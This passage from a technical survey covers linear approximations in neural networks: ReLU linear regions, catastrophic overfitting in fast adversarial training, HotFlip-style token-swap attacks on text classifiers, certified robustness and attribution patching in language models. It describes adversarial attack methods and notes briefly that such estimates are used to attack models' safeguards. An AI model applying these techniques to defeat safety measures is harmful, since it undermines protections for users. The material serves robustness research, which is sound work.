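ReLU networks allow a stricter goal, which is to make the linear estimate exact around each input. Lee and colleagues compute how far from the input it stays exact. If a hidden unit receives the value $z$ before its ReLU, the distance at which it would switch is $|z|/\|\nabla_x z\|_2$, which is DeepFool's formula with $z$ in place of the margin. The smallest such distance over all units is the radius of the largest $\ell_2$ ball around the input in which no unit switches.

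After ordinary training of a four-layer MNIST network, the median radius was 0.0006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening one pixel by a single gray level changes the input by more than six times that amount. Each of the 10,000 test digits lay in its own linear region.

Maximising the radius directly makes for a badly behaved training problem, so Lee and colleagues use a smoother substitute. For each hidden unit they penalise

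$$\|\nabla_x z\|_2^2 + C\max(0,\,1-|z|),$$

which pushes $z$ away from zero and keeps it from changing quickly. The median radius grew to 0.0092 with no loss of accuracy and to 0.0297 for one percentage point less. In the network with the larger regions, some digits of different classes that look alike, such as 1s and 7s, shared a region.

Computing the penalty requires the gradient of every hidden unit, and plain backpropagation made a training step about 240 times slower. Estimating the penalty from a few randomly chosen pixels cut the step to a little over twice the normal time. On an 18-layer network for larger photographs, computing the radius took too much computation, so Lee and colleagues instead measured how much the gradient could change near an image. The penalty reduced the median change by only about 6 percent.

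Even the enlarged regions are much smaller than an adversarial perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST perturbation, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25, has a length of 7, more than 200 times the larger radius. A stable gradient can also be large, as Lee and colleagues point out, so a bigger region does not by itself make a network harder to fool. For robustness, it seems more practical to let the perturbation cross many regions and train the network to have similar gradients in them, as GradAlign and local linearity regularisation do.

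### Explanations and fixes from 2025 and 2026

Misaligned gradients describe the collapse well, but they don't explain what the network has learned. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a fixed answer, and argues that the network overfits to the perturbation as a trigger. This is plausible because FGSM computes its step from the correct label, so the perturbation can reveal that label. It would also explain why accuracy on FGSM images rises sharply. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the collapsing network almost completely forgets features that several classes share.

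Many current fixes change the attack instead of measuring linearity. According to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast methods, N-FGSM starts from noise that can exceed the $\varepsilon$ limit, FGSM-PGI starts from perturbations informed by earlier gradients, and LIET removes label information during training. *SORA* (2026) adds a family of methods that adapt the step size during training. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 results at an $\varepsilon$ of 8 levels, LIET keeps 50.0 percent accuracy under AutoAttack and GradAlign keeps 48.0 percent, so explicitly aligning the gradients is no longer the best way to prevent the collapse.

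The newest explanation attributes catastrophic overfitting to drift in the network's weights. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels and saved the network every 100 batches. Between consecutive saves, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 percent while clean accuracy rose from 73 to 80 percent. The cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to zero. More frequent measurements showed that this cosine began to decline 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, a warning that measuring once per epoch misses. A three-step attack failed to reveal the collapse, since the collapsed network still had 86 percent accuracy under it.

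Pan also kept a slowly updated average of the weights, which stayed at 44 to 46 percent throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5 percent but removed about 70 percent or more of the robustness. Pan concludes that the drift barely affects the training loss, so minimizing the loss does nothing to reverse it. This is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, where accuracy on FGSM images doubled, which ought to lower the training loss noticeably. Pan's training used heavily softened labels, which limit how much greater confidence can lower the loss, and that may explain some of the difference.

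The proposed fix checks accuracy under PGD on held-out images after every epoch and resets the weights to their average if accuracy has dropped more than 8 percentage points below its best. Pan applies it to a training method that also penalises the squared difference between the logits for clean and attacked images, which is in effect a finite-difference penalty on the slope along the attack. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none of four did with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack with the reset averaged 50.5 percent, matching the best multi-step method in the comparison in roughly half the training time.

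With only four runs, Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could be as high as 53 percent. The reset doesn't fix plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too. In one run without the reset, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test set disappeared, so checking PGD accuracy on held-out images would have missed the failure.

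## Replacing a character or token in text

Edits to text, unlike changes to pixels, cannot be made arbitrarily small. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) still used the linear estimate to choose them, mainly against classifiers that read text one character at a time. Later researchers have used the same estimate to study language models' internal features, find tokens that models handle badly, and attack the models' safeguards.

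### Scoring every swap with one backward pass

Let $J$ be the loss on the correct class, and suppose that position $i$ of the text holds token $a$. In a character-level model, each token is a single character. Replacing $a$ with $b$ changes the one-hot vector at that position from $u_a$ to $u_b$. The linear estimate of the change in loss is therefore

$$\nabla_{x_i}J\cdot(u_b-u_a)=\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

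HotFlip picks the position and the new token that make this difference largest.

A token's embedding is its one-hot vector times the embedding matrix, so the derivative for $b$ exists even though $b$ is not in the text. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$, and $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the embeddings of the two tokens, the chain rule turns the estimate into

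$$g_i\cdot(E_b-E_a).$$

The two forms always give the same number, so switching from one-hot gradients to embedding gradients cannot make the estimate more accurate.

One forward and one backward pass give $g_i$ for every position, and a matrix multiplication then scores every swap. A 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet has 13,800 possible single-character swaps, and checking them exactly would take one forward pass each.

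HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps, because each later character in the word moves one place to the right for an insertion or to the left for a deletion. An edit of $N$ swaps has a one-hot perturbation of length $\sqrt{2N}$, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide its score by that length to compare it fairly with a single swap.

To combine several edits, HotFlip uses a *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of the best partly edited texts at each step. It recomputes the gradient for each text before choosing the next edit, much as PGD does after each step on an image. It also adds each edit's score to a running total for that text.

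### HotFlip on news stories and film reviews

The main experiment used AG's News, a collection of news stories in four categories. HotFlip could edit up to 10 percent of a story's characters and kept ten partly edited texts at each step. To avoid changing the meaning, it could not turn a word into another word in the vocabulary, so "mood" could become "mooP" but not "moon". This one edit to "mooP" changed the predicted category of a story about the township of Soweto from "World", with 57 percent confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95 percent.

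For more than 90 percent of stories, HotFlip made the classifier choose a wrong category with at least 90 percent confidence. When the threshold was 50 percent confidence, it edited an average of 4.18 percent of the characters. Human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.49 percent on clean stories to 85.71 percent on edited ones.

Ebrahimi and colleagues then trained classifiers on edited stories. The table compares this method with training on random character swaps and training with small adversarial perturbations added to the character embeddings.

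| Training on AG's News | Error on clean stories | HotFlip success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character swaps | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Adversarial noise on embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip swaps | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on small movements around each embedding helped much less than training on real swaps, which suggests that robustness near an embedding does not carry over well to jumps between embeddings. Even the best classifier remained easy to fool. To save time, training used an attack that made all its swaps at once from a single gradient, while testing used the stronger beam search.

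HotFlip was far less effective on words than on characters. To avoid swaps that change a film review's actual sentiment, such as "good" for "bad", Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to have the same part of speech as the original and an embedding with a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. They also excluded common function words. With one or two swaps, they found only 41 adversarial examples, for 2 percent of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. These strict rules probably account for most of the difference, so the result is weak evidence on whether the linear estimate is worse for words than for characters.

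None of these experiments compares the estimated change in loss with the true change. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) came closer by comparing HotFlip with an exhaustive search. They allowed up to three typos per sentence in film reviews, each replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key, and ran the classifier on every possible combination (1,436,026 for one sentence).

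| Training, character-level film reviews | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy under exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| HotFlip typos | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The classifier trained on HotFlip typos looks robust when HotFlip chooses the typos, but not when every typo is tried. The gap between the two tests was 26 percentage points with ordinary training and 49 with HotFlip training, so the classifier had mostly learned to resist the edits that HotFlip tends to find. One-step adversarial training on images can fail in a similar way. For word swaps, where no sentence had more than 5,136 variants, the gap was at most about two points.

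These gaps reflect both the error of the linear estimate and HotFlip's failure to search every combination. The last row uses a training method covered under "Certificates for word substitutions" below.

### Why a swap strains the approximation

If the linear estimate is poor for an image, an attacker can take a shorter step. In text, replacing token $a$ with token $b$ always moves the embedding a distance of $\|E_b - E_a\|$, so an attacker can only shorten the step by choosing a different token.

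The points between two embeddings don't correspond to any text. Ordinary training never runs the model at these points, so it does little to keep the loss from curving there.

Distance also distorts the ranking, because the score is the product of the gradient's length, the jump's length and the cosine of the angle between them. A distant token can therefore outrank a nearby one that lines up better with the gradient. The possible error grows with the square of the distance, while the score grows only in proportion to it, so the highest-scoring tokens tend to include those with the least reliable estimates.

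A small example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose that embeddings have two coordinates, the current token lies at the origin, and the loss is

$$J = e_1 + e_2 - e_1^2.$$

The gradient at the origin is $(1,1)$. A token at $(2,0)$ gets a score of +2, but swapping it in changes the loss by $2 - 4 = -2$. A token at $(0, 0.5)$ gets a score of +0.5, and the true change is also +0.5. An attacker who picks the token with the higher score therefore lowers the loss instead of raising it. The score is wrong because the first token is too far from the origin. A token in the same direction but closer, at $(0.5, 0)$, would have raised the loss by 0.25.

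Several edits can also interfere with one another. In the same example, let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be sums over the embeddings of two words, and suppose each word has a swap that adds 0.5 to $e_1$. Either swap alone raises the loss by 0.25, but together they leave it unchanged. Using the gradient at the original text, the predicted increase for the pair is 1. HotFlip's beam search recomputes the gradient after the first swap, when the slope along $e_1$ has fallen to zero, so its predicted increase is 0.5, which is closer but still too high. Later sections cover rewording a whole prompt, where interactions matter more, and saturated attention, which is another source of error in transformers.

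An edit that looks minor to a reader can greatly change the network's internal representation of a word. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the five words nearest to the new representation included "moral" and "coral" but not "local". They chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often changing a single character has such an effect.

### How well the gradient ranks swaps in Gemma 2 2B

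Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, tested the ranking directly on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature, which helps researchers work out what the feature represents. The features came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network trained to represent each hidden state using a few active features out of many thousands. The estimate is the same as HotFlip's, except that it uses the feature's activation instead of the loss, and the aim is to raise that activation.

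For 50 features, Cardoso and colleagues took prompts from earlier optimisation runs and sampled new swaps from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest. They ran the model on each edited prompt to see which swaps raised the activation. These helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranks, whereas most would have been near the top if the estimate ordered tokens well. However, the top ranks produced a disproportionate share of the total gain in activation.

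Both results can be true because the first is a count of helpful swaps and the second is their total gain. Suppose a high-ranked group and a low-ranked group each contain ten helpful swaps. In the low-ranked group, each one raises the activation by 1, for a total of 10. In the high-ranked group, nine raise it by 1 and the tenth raises it by 21, for a total of 30. The high-ranked group then has half of the helpful swaps but three quarters of the gain.

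This pattern is likely when a feature responds to one particular token, because inserting that token produces a large gain and other helpful swaps produce small ones. A noisy ranking can still be useful if it often places that token near the top.

The even spread was found only among the 1,024 tested tokens, which were already the top 0.4 percent by gradient of Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000. When Cardoso and colleagues sampled tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, more of the helpful swaps had high ranks. The gradient therefore seems useful for narrowing down the vocabulary but poor at ordering the tokens that remain.

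The gradient ranking also misses some good tokens. In another test, Cardoso and colleagues sampled replacements from the model's next-token predictions. Many of the helpful replacements ranked high by gradient, but another cluster ranked very low. The tokens at the bottom of the ranking were mostly punctuation and formatting, which the gradient consistently ranked too low.

Cardoso and colleagues' optimisation method, also called ADAPT, therefore takes about half its swaps from the gradient ranking and half from the model's predictions, and runs the model on every candidate. For 70.4 percent of 486 features, it reached a higher activation than a search guided only by the gradient. ADAPT also chooses its starting prompts more carefully, so the mixture of swaps may not explain all of the improvement.

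The study compares ranks with gains but does not report how far the estimated change in activation was from the true change, so the size of the remainder is still unknown.

### Nearby tokens and exact checks

One remedy is to consider only short jumps. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, do this to find *glitch tokens*, which a language model fails to repeat when asked, often because they were rare in its training data. GlitchMiner looks for tokens that make the model uncertain, measured by the entropy $H$ of its prediction. Starting from a token $t_0$, it estimates the entropy for another token $t$ as

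$$H(t) \approx H(t_0) + \nabla H(t_0)\cdot(E_t - E_{t_0}),$$

but only for the 32 tokens whose embeddings are nearest to that of $t_0$. It then computes the exact entropy for the eight with the highest estimates and moves to the best of them. In the ranking example, a distance limit of 1 would exclude the misleading token at $(2,0)$ and keep the helpful one.

Across ten language models, GlitchMiner found an average of 612 glitch tokens in its first 1,000 guesses, compared with 554 for the best earlier method. Detection dropped when Wu and colleagues removed the distance restriction, and generally fell as they enlarged the neighbourhood. They conclude that the Taylor approximation works better close to the starting token.

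This is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Earlier researchers found that glitch tokens tend to cluster in embedding space, so a search that stays near one glitch token is likely to find others even if its entropy estimates are poor. Comparing estimated and exact entropy at different distances would settle it.

Another remedy is to use the estimate only to draw up a shortlist, then run the model on every swap on it. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, did this for classifiers based on BERT, an early transformer that learned to fill in missing words. They replace the word at position $k$ with BERT's mask token, which stands for a missing word, and estimate the log probability of the correct class for each possible new word $w$:

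$$\log p(y\mid s_k) + g_k\cdot(E_w - E_{\text{mask}}).$$

Here $s_k$ is the masked text and $g_k$ is the gradient with respect to the mask's embedding. Xu and colleagues test the swaps from the lowest estimate up and stop after a set number of consecutive failures. They then try words that have already changed the prediction for other texts.

Their robustness score is the percentage of text-word pairs in which the prediction stays the same no matter where the word is swapped into the text. To check the shortlist, they also tested every swap on news stories and film reviews.

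| Data | Score from shortlist | Score from testing every swap | Time to test every swap | Harmful pairs found by shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 91.5 | 90.9 | 197 GPU hours | 93% |
| Film reviews | 86.4 | 83.8 | 115 GPU hours | 84% |

The last column is calculated from the two scores. On news stories, for example, 9.1 percent of pairs were harmful, and the shortlist found most of them (8.5 percent of all pairs). This result is partly due to the second stage, which doesn't use the gradient. The shortlist can overstate robustness but not understate it, because it counts a pair as harmful only after the classifier has made the error. The score doesn't account for whether the edited text still makes sense, so it includes many swaps that a reader would notice.

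The search found a larger number of harmful swaps in the same time when it started from the mask rather than the original word. This may be because the classifier is often very confident on the original text, which makes the gradient of the log probability tiny, and masking a word can reduce that confidence. Starting from the mask requires a separate forward and backward pass for each position, or about 43 for an average news story. To generate training data, Xu and colleagues went back to starting from the original word, which requires only one forward and backward pass.

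### Certificates for word substitutions

Testing a shortlist of swaps can prove that a classifier is vulnerable but not that it is safe. Testing every combination of swaps would prove safety, but a typical film review has far too many to test. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace every word in a review with one of up to eight similar words, provided the result passed a check for plausible English. Under these rules, the median review had $10^{31}$ variants.

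They certified all the variants at once with *interval bound propagation*. For each word, the method takes the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the word and all its allowed substitutes. It then computes lower and upper bounds on each unit in the next layer, and repeats this layer by layer up to the output. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case these bounds allow, no combination of substitutes can change the prediction. The method doesn't use the gradient at the original text, so there is no Taylor remainder to bound.

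However, the intervals can become very wide. In the ranking example, the three tokens at $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,0.5)$ fit in a box with $e_1$ between 0 and 2 and $e_2$ between 0 and 0.5. Since $e_1^2$ is between 0 and 4, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound on the loss of $2 + 0.5 - 0 = 2.5$, while the true maximum over the three tokens is 0.5. Part of the excess comes from including points such as $(2, 0.5)$ that match no token, and the rest comes from treating $e_1$ and $e_1^2$ as if they could vary independently.

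Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by training the network to minimise the worst-case loss that the intervals allow. For a convolutional network trained this way, they could certify 74.2 percent of IMDB film reviews. Its accuracy under a search-based attack was 75.0 percent, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. After ordinary training, the same architecture had 7.9 percent accuracy under attack, and the method could certify only 0.1 percent of reviews. The robust training lowered clean accuracy from 89 to 81 percent. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while running the attack took over three hours.

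Training also had to change the embeddings. Similar words can be far apart in an ordinary embedding space, which makes the boxes large. Jia and colleagues added a layer that learns to rearrange the word vectors to make the boxes tighter. Without it, they could certify no more than 52.2 percent of reviews. Huang and colleagues also got tighter bounds from embeddings that place synonyms closer together.

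To cover up to three typos, Huang and colleagues used a tighter shape than a box, because a box around all possible typos would also include texts in which every character had changed. Their interval-trained classifier kept 73.1 percent accuracy under exhaustive search (see the earlier table). Computing the bounds took as much computation as two forward passes per sentence.

These results are for small networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the intervals grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to certify anything for BERT. Its smoothing-based method certified 76.45 percent of IMDB reviews and 90.58 percent of Yelp reviews.

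*Growth bound matrices* return to gradients but cover a whole region. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, find a number $M_{ij}$ that the size of the derivative of output $i$ with respect to input $j$ never exceeds anywhere in the region. The true change in output $i$ is then at most

$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

This bound has the same form as the linear one, but it limits the true change because $M_{ij}$ bounds the slope at every point along the jump. RecurJac's bounds on the Jacobian work in the same way. In the ranking example, the slope along $e_1$ is $1 - 2e_1$, which reaches a size of 3 inside the box. The limit for the jump to $(2,0)$ is therefore $3 \times 2 = 6$, which is valid but much larger than the true change of −2.

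Bouri and Saoud add the sum of all $M_{ij}$ to the training loss. On IMDB, their convolutional network was 90.2 percent accurate on clean text and between 76.3 and 84.3 percent accurate under three attacks. Training a recurrent network this way took 25 seconds per pass through the data, compared with almost five minutes with interval bounds.

The 84.3 percent that they call "certified robust accuracy" is only the accuracy under one attack, which searches for harmful combinations of substitutes. A different attack could lower it, as two of the three did. The matrices also cover only part of each network, such as one cell of the recurrent network, so a certificate for the whole classifier would need bounds on the remaining layers. Jia and colleagues' 74.2 percent is lower but guaranteed.

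Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add a limit on curvature. If $T_{ijk}$ is at least the size of every second derivative of output $i$ in the region, they bound the change by

$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| + \tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|.$$

The first term was already a valid bound, so adding a second term can only loosen it. For the jump to $(2,0)$, the bound rises from 6 to 10. A curvature term tightens a bound only if the first term uses the gradient at the original text instead of its maximum over the region, as in Sharifi and Fazlyab's method. Penalising curvature during training could still make a network more robust, even if the added term loosens the bound.

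Under the combination attack, a convolutional network's reported accuracy on questions from Yahoo! Answers rose from 67.3 to 90.7 percent. However, the new figure counts only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack, and clean accuracy fell from 72.8 to 63.3 percent. Multiplying the new figure by the new clean accuracy gives a rough accuracy over all texts, which the older figures appear to measure.

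| Network and data | Growth bounds, under attack | With curvature, as reported | With curvature, clean accuracy | With curvature, under attack, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, IMDB | 84.3% | 92.3% | 79.4% | about 73% |
| Recurrent, IMDB | 84.3% | 92.4% | 88.4% | about 82% |
| Convolutional, Yahoo! | 67.3% | 90.7% | 63.3% | about 57% |
| Recurrent, Yahoo! | 68.6% | 89.8% | 66.4% | about 60% |

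On this basis, adding the curvature penalty lowered accuracy under attack in all four cases, as it did for the other two attacks that Bouri and colleagues tested. The penalty has no effect on ReLU networks with max-pooling, because their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the convolutional networks used a smooth activation function.

A certificate for word substitutions also depends on the list of allowed substitutes, and Bouri and Saoud point out that an attacker does not have to use the defender's list. None of these certificates cover an attacker who adds or deletes a word.

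## Attribution patching inside language models

The token-swap experiments mostly tested whether the gradient finds useful swaps, and gave little evidence of how close the estimated change is to the true one. Researchers who study the internal workings of language models have measured this error directly. They use the linear estimate to replace a slow but exact experiment, so they can check the estimate by running that experiment on some cases.

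### Copying an activation from one run into another

The exact experiment, *activation patching*, requires two prompts that differ in a key word. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses a pair about which country a city is in. The first prompt names Barcelona, so the answer is Spain, and the second names Beijing. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores its *activations*, the intermediate numbers and vectors it computes. The researcher then reruns the Barcelona prompt, but replaces one activation with its value from the Beijing run and lets the later layers compute from there. If the log probability of "Spain" drops, the answer depends on information in that activation.

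The activation can be the value of a single hidden unit (a *neuron*), a whole hidden state, or the output of an *attention head*, one of several components in each attention layer that move information between tokens. Each activation takes a separate run. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

*Attribution patching*, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*, replaces these runs with the linear estimate. Let $M(a)$ be the output of interest as a function of one activation $a$, and let $\delta$ be the difference between its values in the two runs. The true effect and its estimate are

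$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \quad\text{and}\quad \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every activation at once.

Attribution patching is a good test of the linear approximation because a patched run gives the true change to compare it with. The step also has a realistic size, since it runs between two activations that the model produced while reading ordinary text. As with a token swap, the researcher can't shorten the step to keep the remainder small.

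### Estimated and true effects of connections

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, patched the connections between components, such as the one that carries an attention head's output to a later head. They compared estimated and true effects in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates accounted for only 27 percent of the variation in the true effects ($R^2 = 0.27$).

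The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues take as a sign that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. I doubt that the slope shows this, because scatter alone flattens a fitted line. For an ordinary least-squares fit, a correlation of 0.52 (the square root of 0.27) and a slope of 0.53 imply that the estimated and true effects were about equally spread out. The estimates were imprecise but do not seem to have been too large in general.

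The most extreme attribution patching estimates were too large. Syed and colleagues took the activation for one of these connections and moved it gradually from its original value to its value in the other run. The output rose steeply at first and then more slowly, so the tangent at the starting point overestimated the rise. The other outliers behaved in the same way.

The linear estimate fails completely for some outputs, such as KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. KL divergence is zero before any patch and can't be negative, so the unpatched model is at a minimum, where every gradient is zero. Attribution patching therefore estimates that every component has zero effect.

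Imprecise estimates were still good enough to find a *circuit*, the part of a network responsible for a task. Syed and colleagues kept the connections with the largest estimates and compared them with circuits earlier researchers had found for three tasks. On average, this recovered the circuits better than ACDC, a slower method that uses exact patching. In one task, the model reads "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" and has to supply the other name. On that task, only six connections outside the known circuit had estimates larger than 0.25 in magnitude. The known circuits are imperfect, so the comparison is noisy.

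### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that attribution patching misses, and found two reasons it misses them. The first is the softmax inside an attention head. For every token position, the head computes a *query* vector and a *key* vector. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is a score, and softmax turns each query's scores into *attention weights* that add up to 1. The head uses these weights to average information across positions. If only one key changes, the weight on its position is a sigmoid of its score relative to the other scores.

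Suppose this relative score is 8 in the original run, so the weight is $\sigma(8) = 0.9997$, and the patched key lowers it to −2, where the weight is 0.119. The true change in weight is −0.880. The slope of the sigmoid at 8 is only 0.000335, so the linear estimate is $-10 \times 0.000335 = -0.0034$, more than 260 times too small. If the log probability of the answer rises by 3 per unit of attention weight, the patch lowers the log probability by 2.64, but attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.01. The same saturation produces blank regions in saliency maps.

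The estimate can also be far too large. At a score of 0, the slope is 0.25, so a patch that raises the score from 0 to 8 has an estimated effect of +2 on the weight. The true effect is +0.5, and no weight can exceed 1.

The fix is to compute the softmax exactly and use the linear approximation only for the layers after it. For each patched query or key, the program recalculates the attention weights and multiplies their change by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the example this gives $-0.880 \times 3 = -2.64$, which is the true effect because the rest of the example is linear. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

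Kramár and colleagues tested the fix on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. On the city prompts, many of the attention components that the plain estimate missed were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights a lot. Recomputing the softmax accounted for most of the improvement on these prompts.

### Effects that cancel

The second cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the linear estimate is exact for the direct effect but overstates the indirect one by 10 percent, as −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01. This is a tenth of the true value, so the component drops far down the ranking.

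To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero. They sum the absolute values of the estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The combined score is $(1.00 + 0 + 0.10)/11 = 0.10$, which is no longer close to zero, though it matches the true effect only by coincidence.

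This step, called *GradDrop*, greatly improved the ranks of the worst-missed neurons on the city prompts. Cancellation plausibly explains why two of the three neurons that Kramár and colleagues highlight were missed, since their direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

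Kramár and colleagues tested rankings rather than effect sizes, counting how many runs it takes to find the components with the largest true effects when exact patching checks the candidates in order of their estimates. Even without the fixes, attribution patching needed fewer runs than every alternative they tried, and it worked only somewhat less well on two unrelated passages of text. To check for missed components, they also patched random subsets of the unchecked ones and calculated an upper confidence limit on the largest remaining effect. That limit is statistical and assumes that the sampled effects are roughly normally distributed.

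Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, later reimplemented the two fixes for Pythia-410M, a smaller model from the same family, and measured the error with and without them. It fell from 4.4 to 2.9 percent for attention heads, but only from 35.2 to 33.8 percent for neurons. *RelP* (2025) changes the backward pass more thoroughly, replacing the local gradients with coefficients from a method that distributes the output backwards through the network by fixed rules.

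### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang's own correction adds the next term of the Taylor series. If $H$ is the Hessian of $M$ at the original activation, the new estimate is

$$\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

The program computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiates the result. This gives the *Hessian-vector product* $H\delta$ in one more backward pass, without building $H$.

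The remaining error is at most $L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$, where $L_3$ bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the step. Zhang and Wang estimate $L_3$ from three points on the path, so the resulting error bound is not guaranteed, as with CLEVER's samples. The actual error exceeded this estimated bound in 18 percent of cases for GPT-2 and 5 percent for Gemma 2 2B.

For long steps, they split $\delta$ into $K$ equal parts and compute a new gradient and Hessian-vector product at the start of each. This divides the bound by $K^2$. In the attention example, where the score falls from 8 to −2, the methods give the following results.

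| Method | Change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| First-order estimate | −0.003 |
| With the second-order term | −0.020 |
| Second-order, five steps | −0.950 |
| **True change** | **−0.880** |

A single second-order step hardly helps, because the sigmoid is so flat at 8 that its second derivative is also tiny. Five steps come within 8 percent, because the later steps start where the sigmoid is steep.

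Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning. Their *reliability score* is its size relative to the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta|}.$$

A score near 1 means the omitted curvature may be as large as the estimate. In the attention example the score is 5, which correctly flags an estimate that the single-step correction can't fix. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40 percent of all components, and about a third of those flags were correct.

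One proposal is to compute the score for every component and correct only those it flags. But the score already includes the correction, so leaving the other components uncorrected saves no computation. I think the score is more useful for choosing which components should get several steps or an exact run.

The size of the error depends strongly on what the researcher patches. The table gives median relative errors for Pythia-410M.

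| Patched activation | First-order error | Second-order error |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Whole hidden state | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the layers after the patched component rather than to the component's own nonlinearity. The two neuron rows are strong evidence against this for neurons. Moving the patch from before the activation function to after it reduces the error from 35 to 4 percent, and no other operation lies between those two points.

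Their main evidence is that a correction based on the activation function's own second derivative gave errors above 750 percent. But the correction, as they write it, leaves out how strongly the neuron's output affects $M$, so a neuron with a sharply curved activation function but almost no influence on the answer would get a large correction it doesn't need. The explanation is much more convincing for attention heads and hidden states, which have no activation function of their own at the patching point.

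Median errors can hide large errors for individual components. On the task with the two names, one GPT-2 attention head that detects repeated words had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Adding the second-order term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 would also have flagged it.

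Zhang and Wang report the mean error on the same task for the five components with the largest true effects. They express this error as a share of the range of true effects.

| Model | First-order | Second-order | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

On Pythia-410M, a single second-order step overshot enough to double the error. Five steps still left most of the error, and part of what remains probably isn't a Taylor remainder. Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, but its error was 17.3 percent with 10 steps and 18.5 percent with 35.

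The second-order correction's main advantage over integrated gradients is speed. With equal computation on smaller models, the five-step version tied with integrated gradients on seven of nine tasks and did better on two. On models with at least 8 billion parameters, Zhang and Wang estimated that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task, while their single-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours. Their method is faster because it multiplies the Hessian by the changes in all components at once. Each component's share of the product therefore includes its interactions with the others, which would be absent if it were patched alone.

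### Learning the error from a few exact runs

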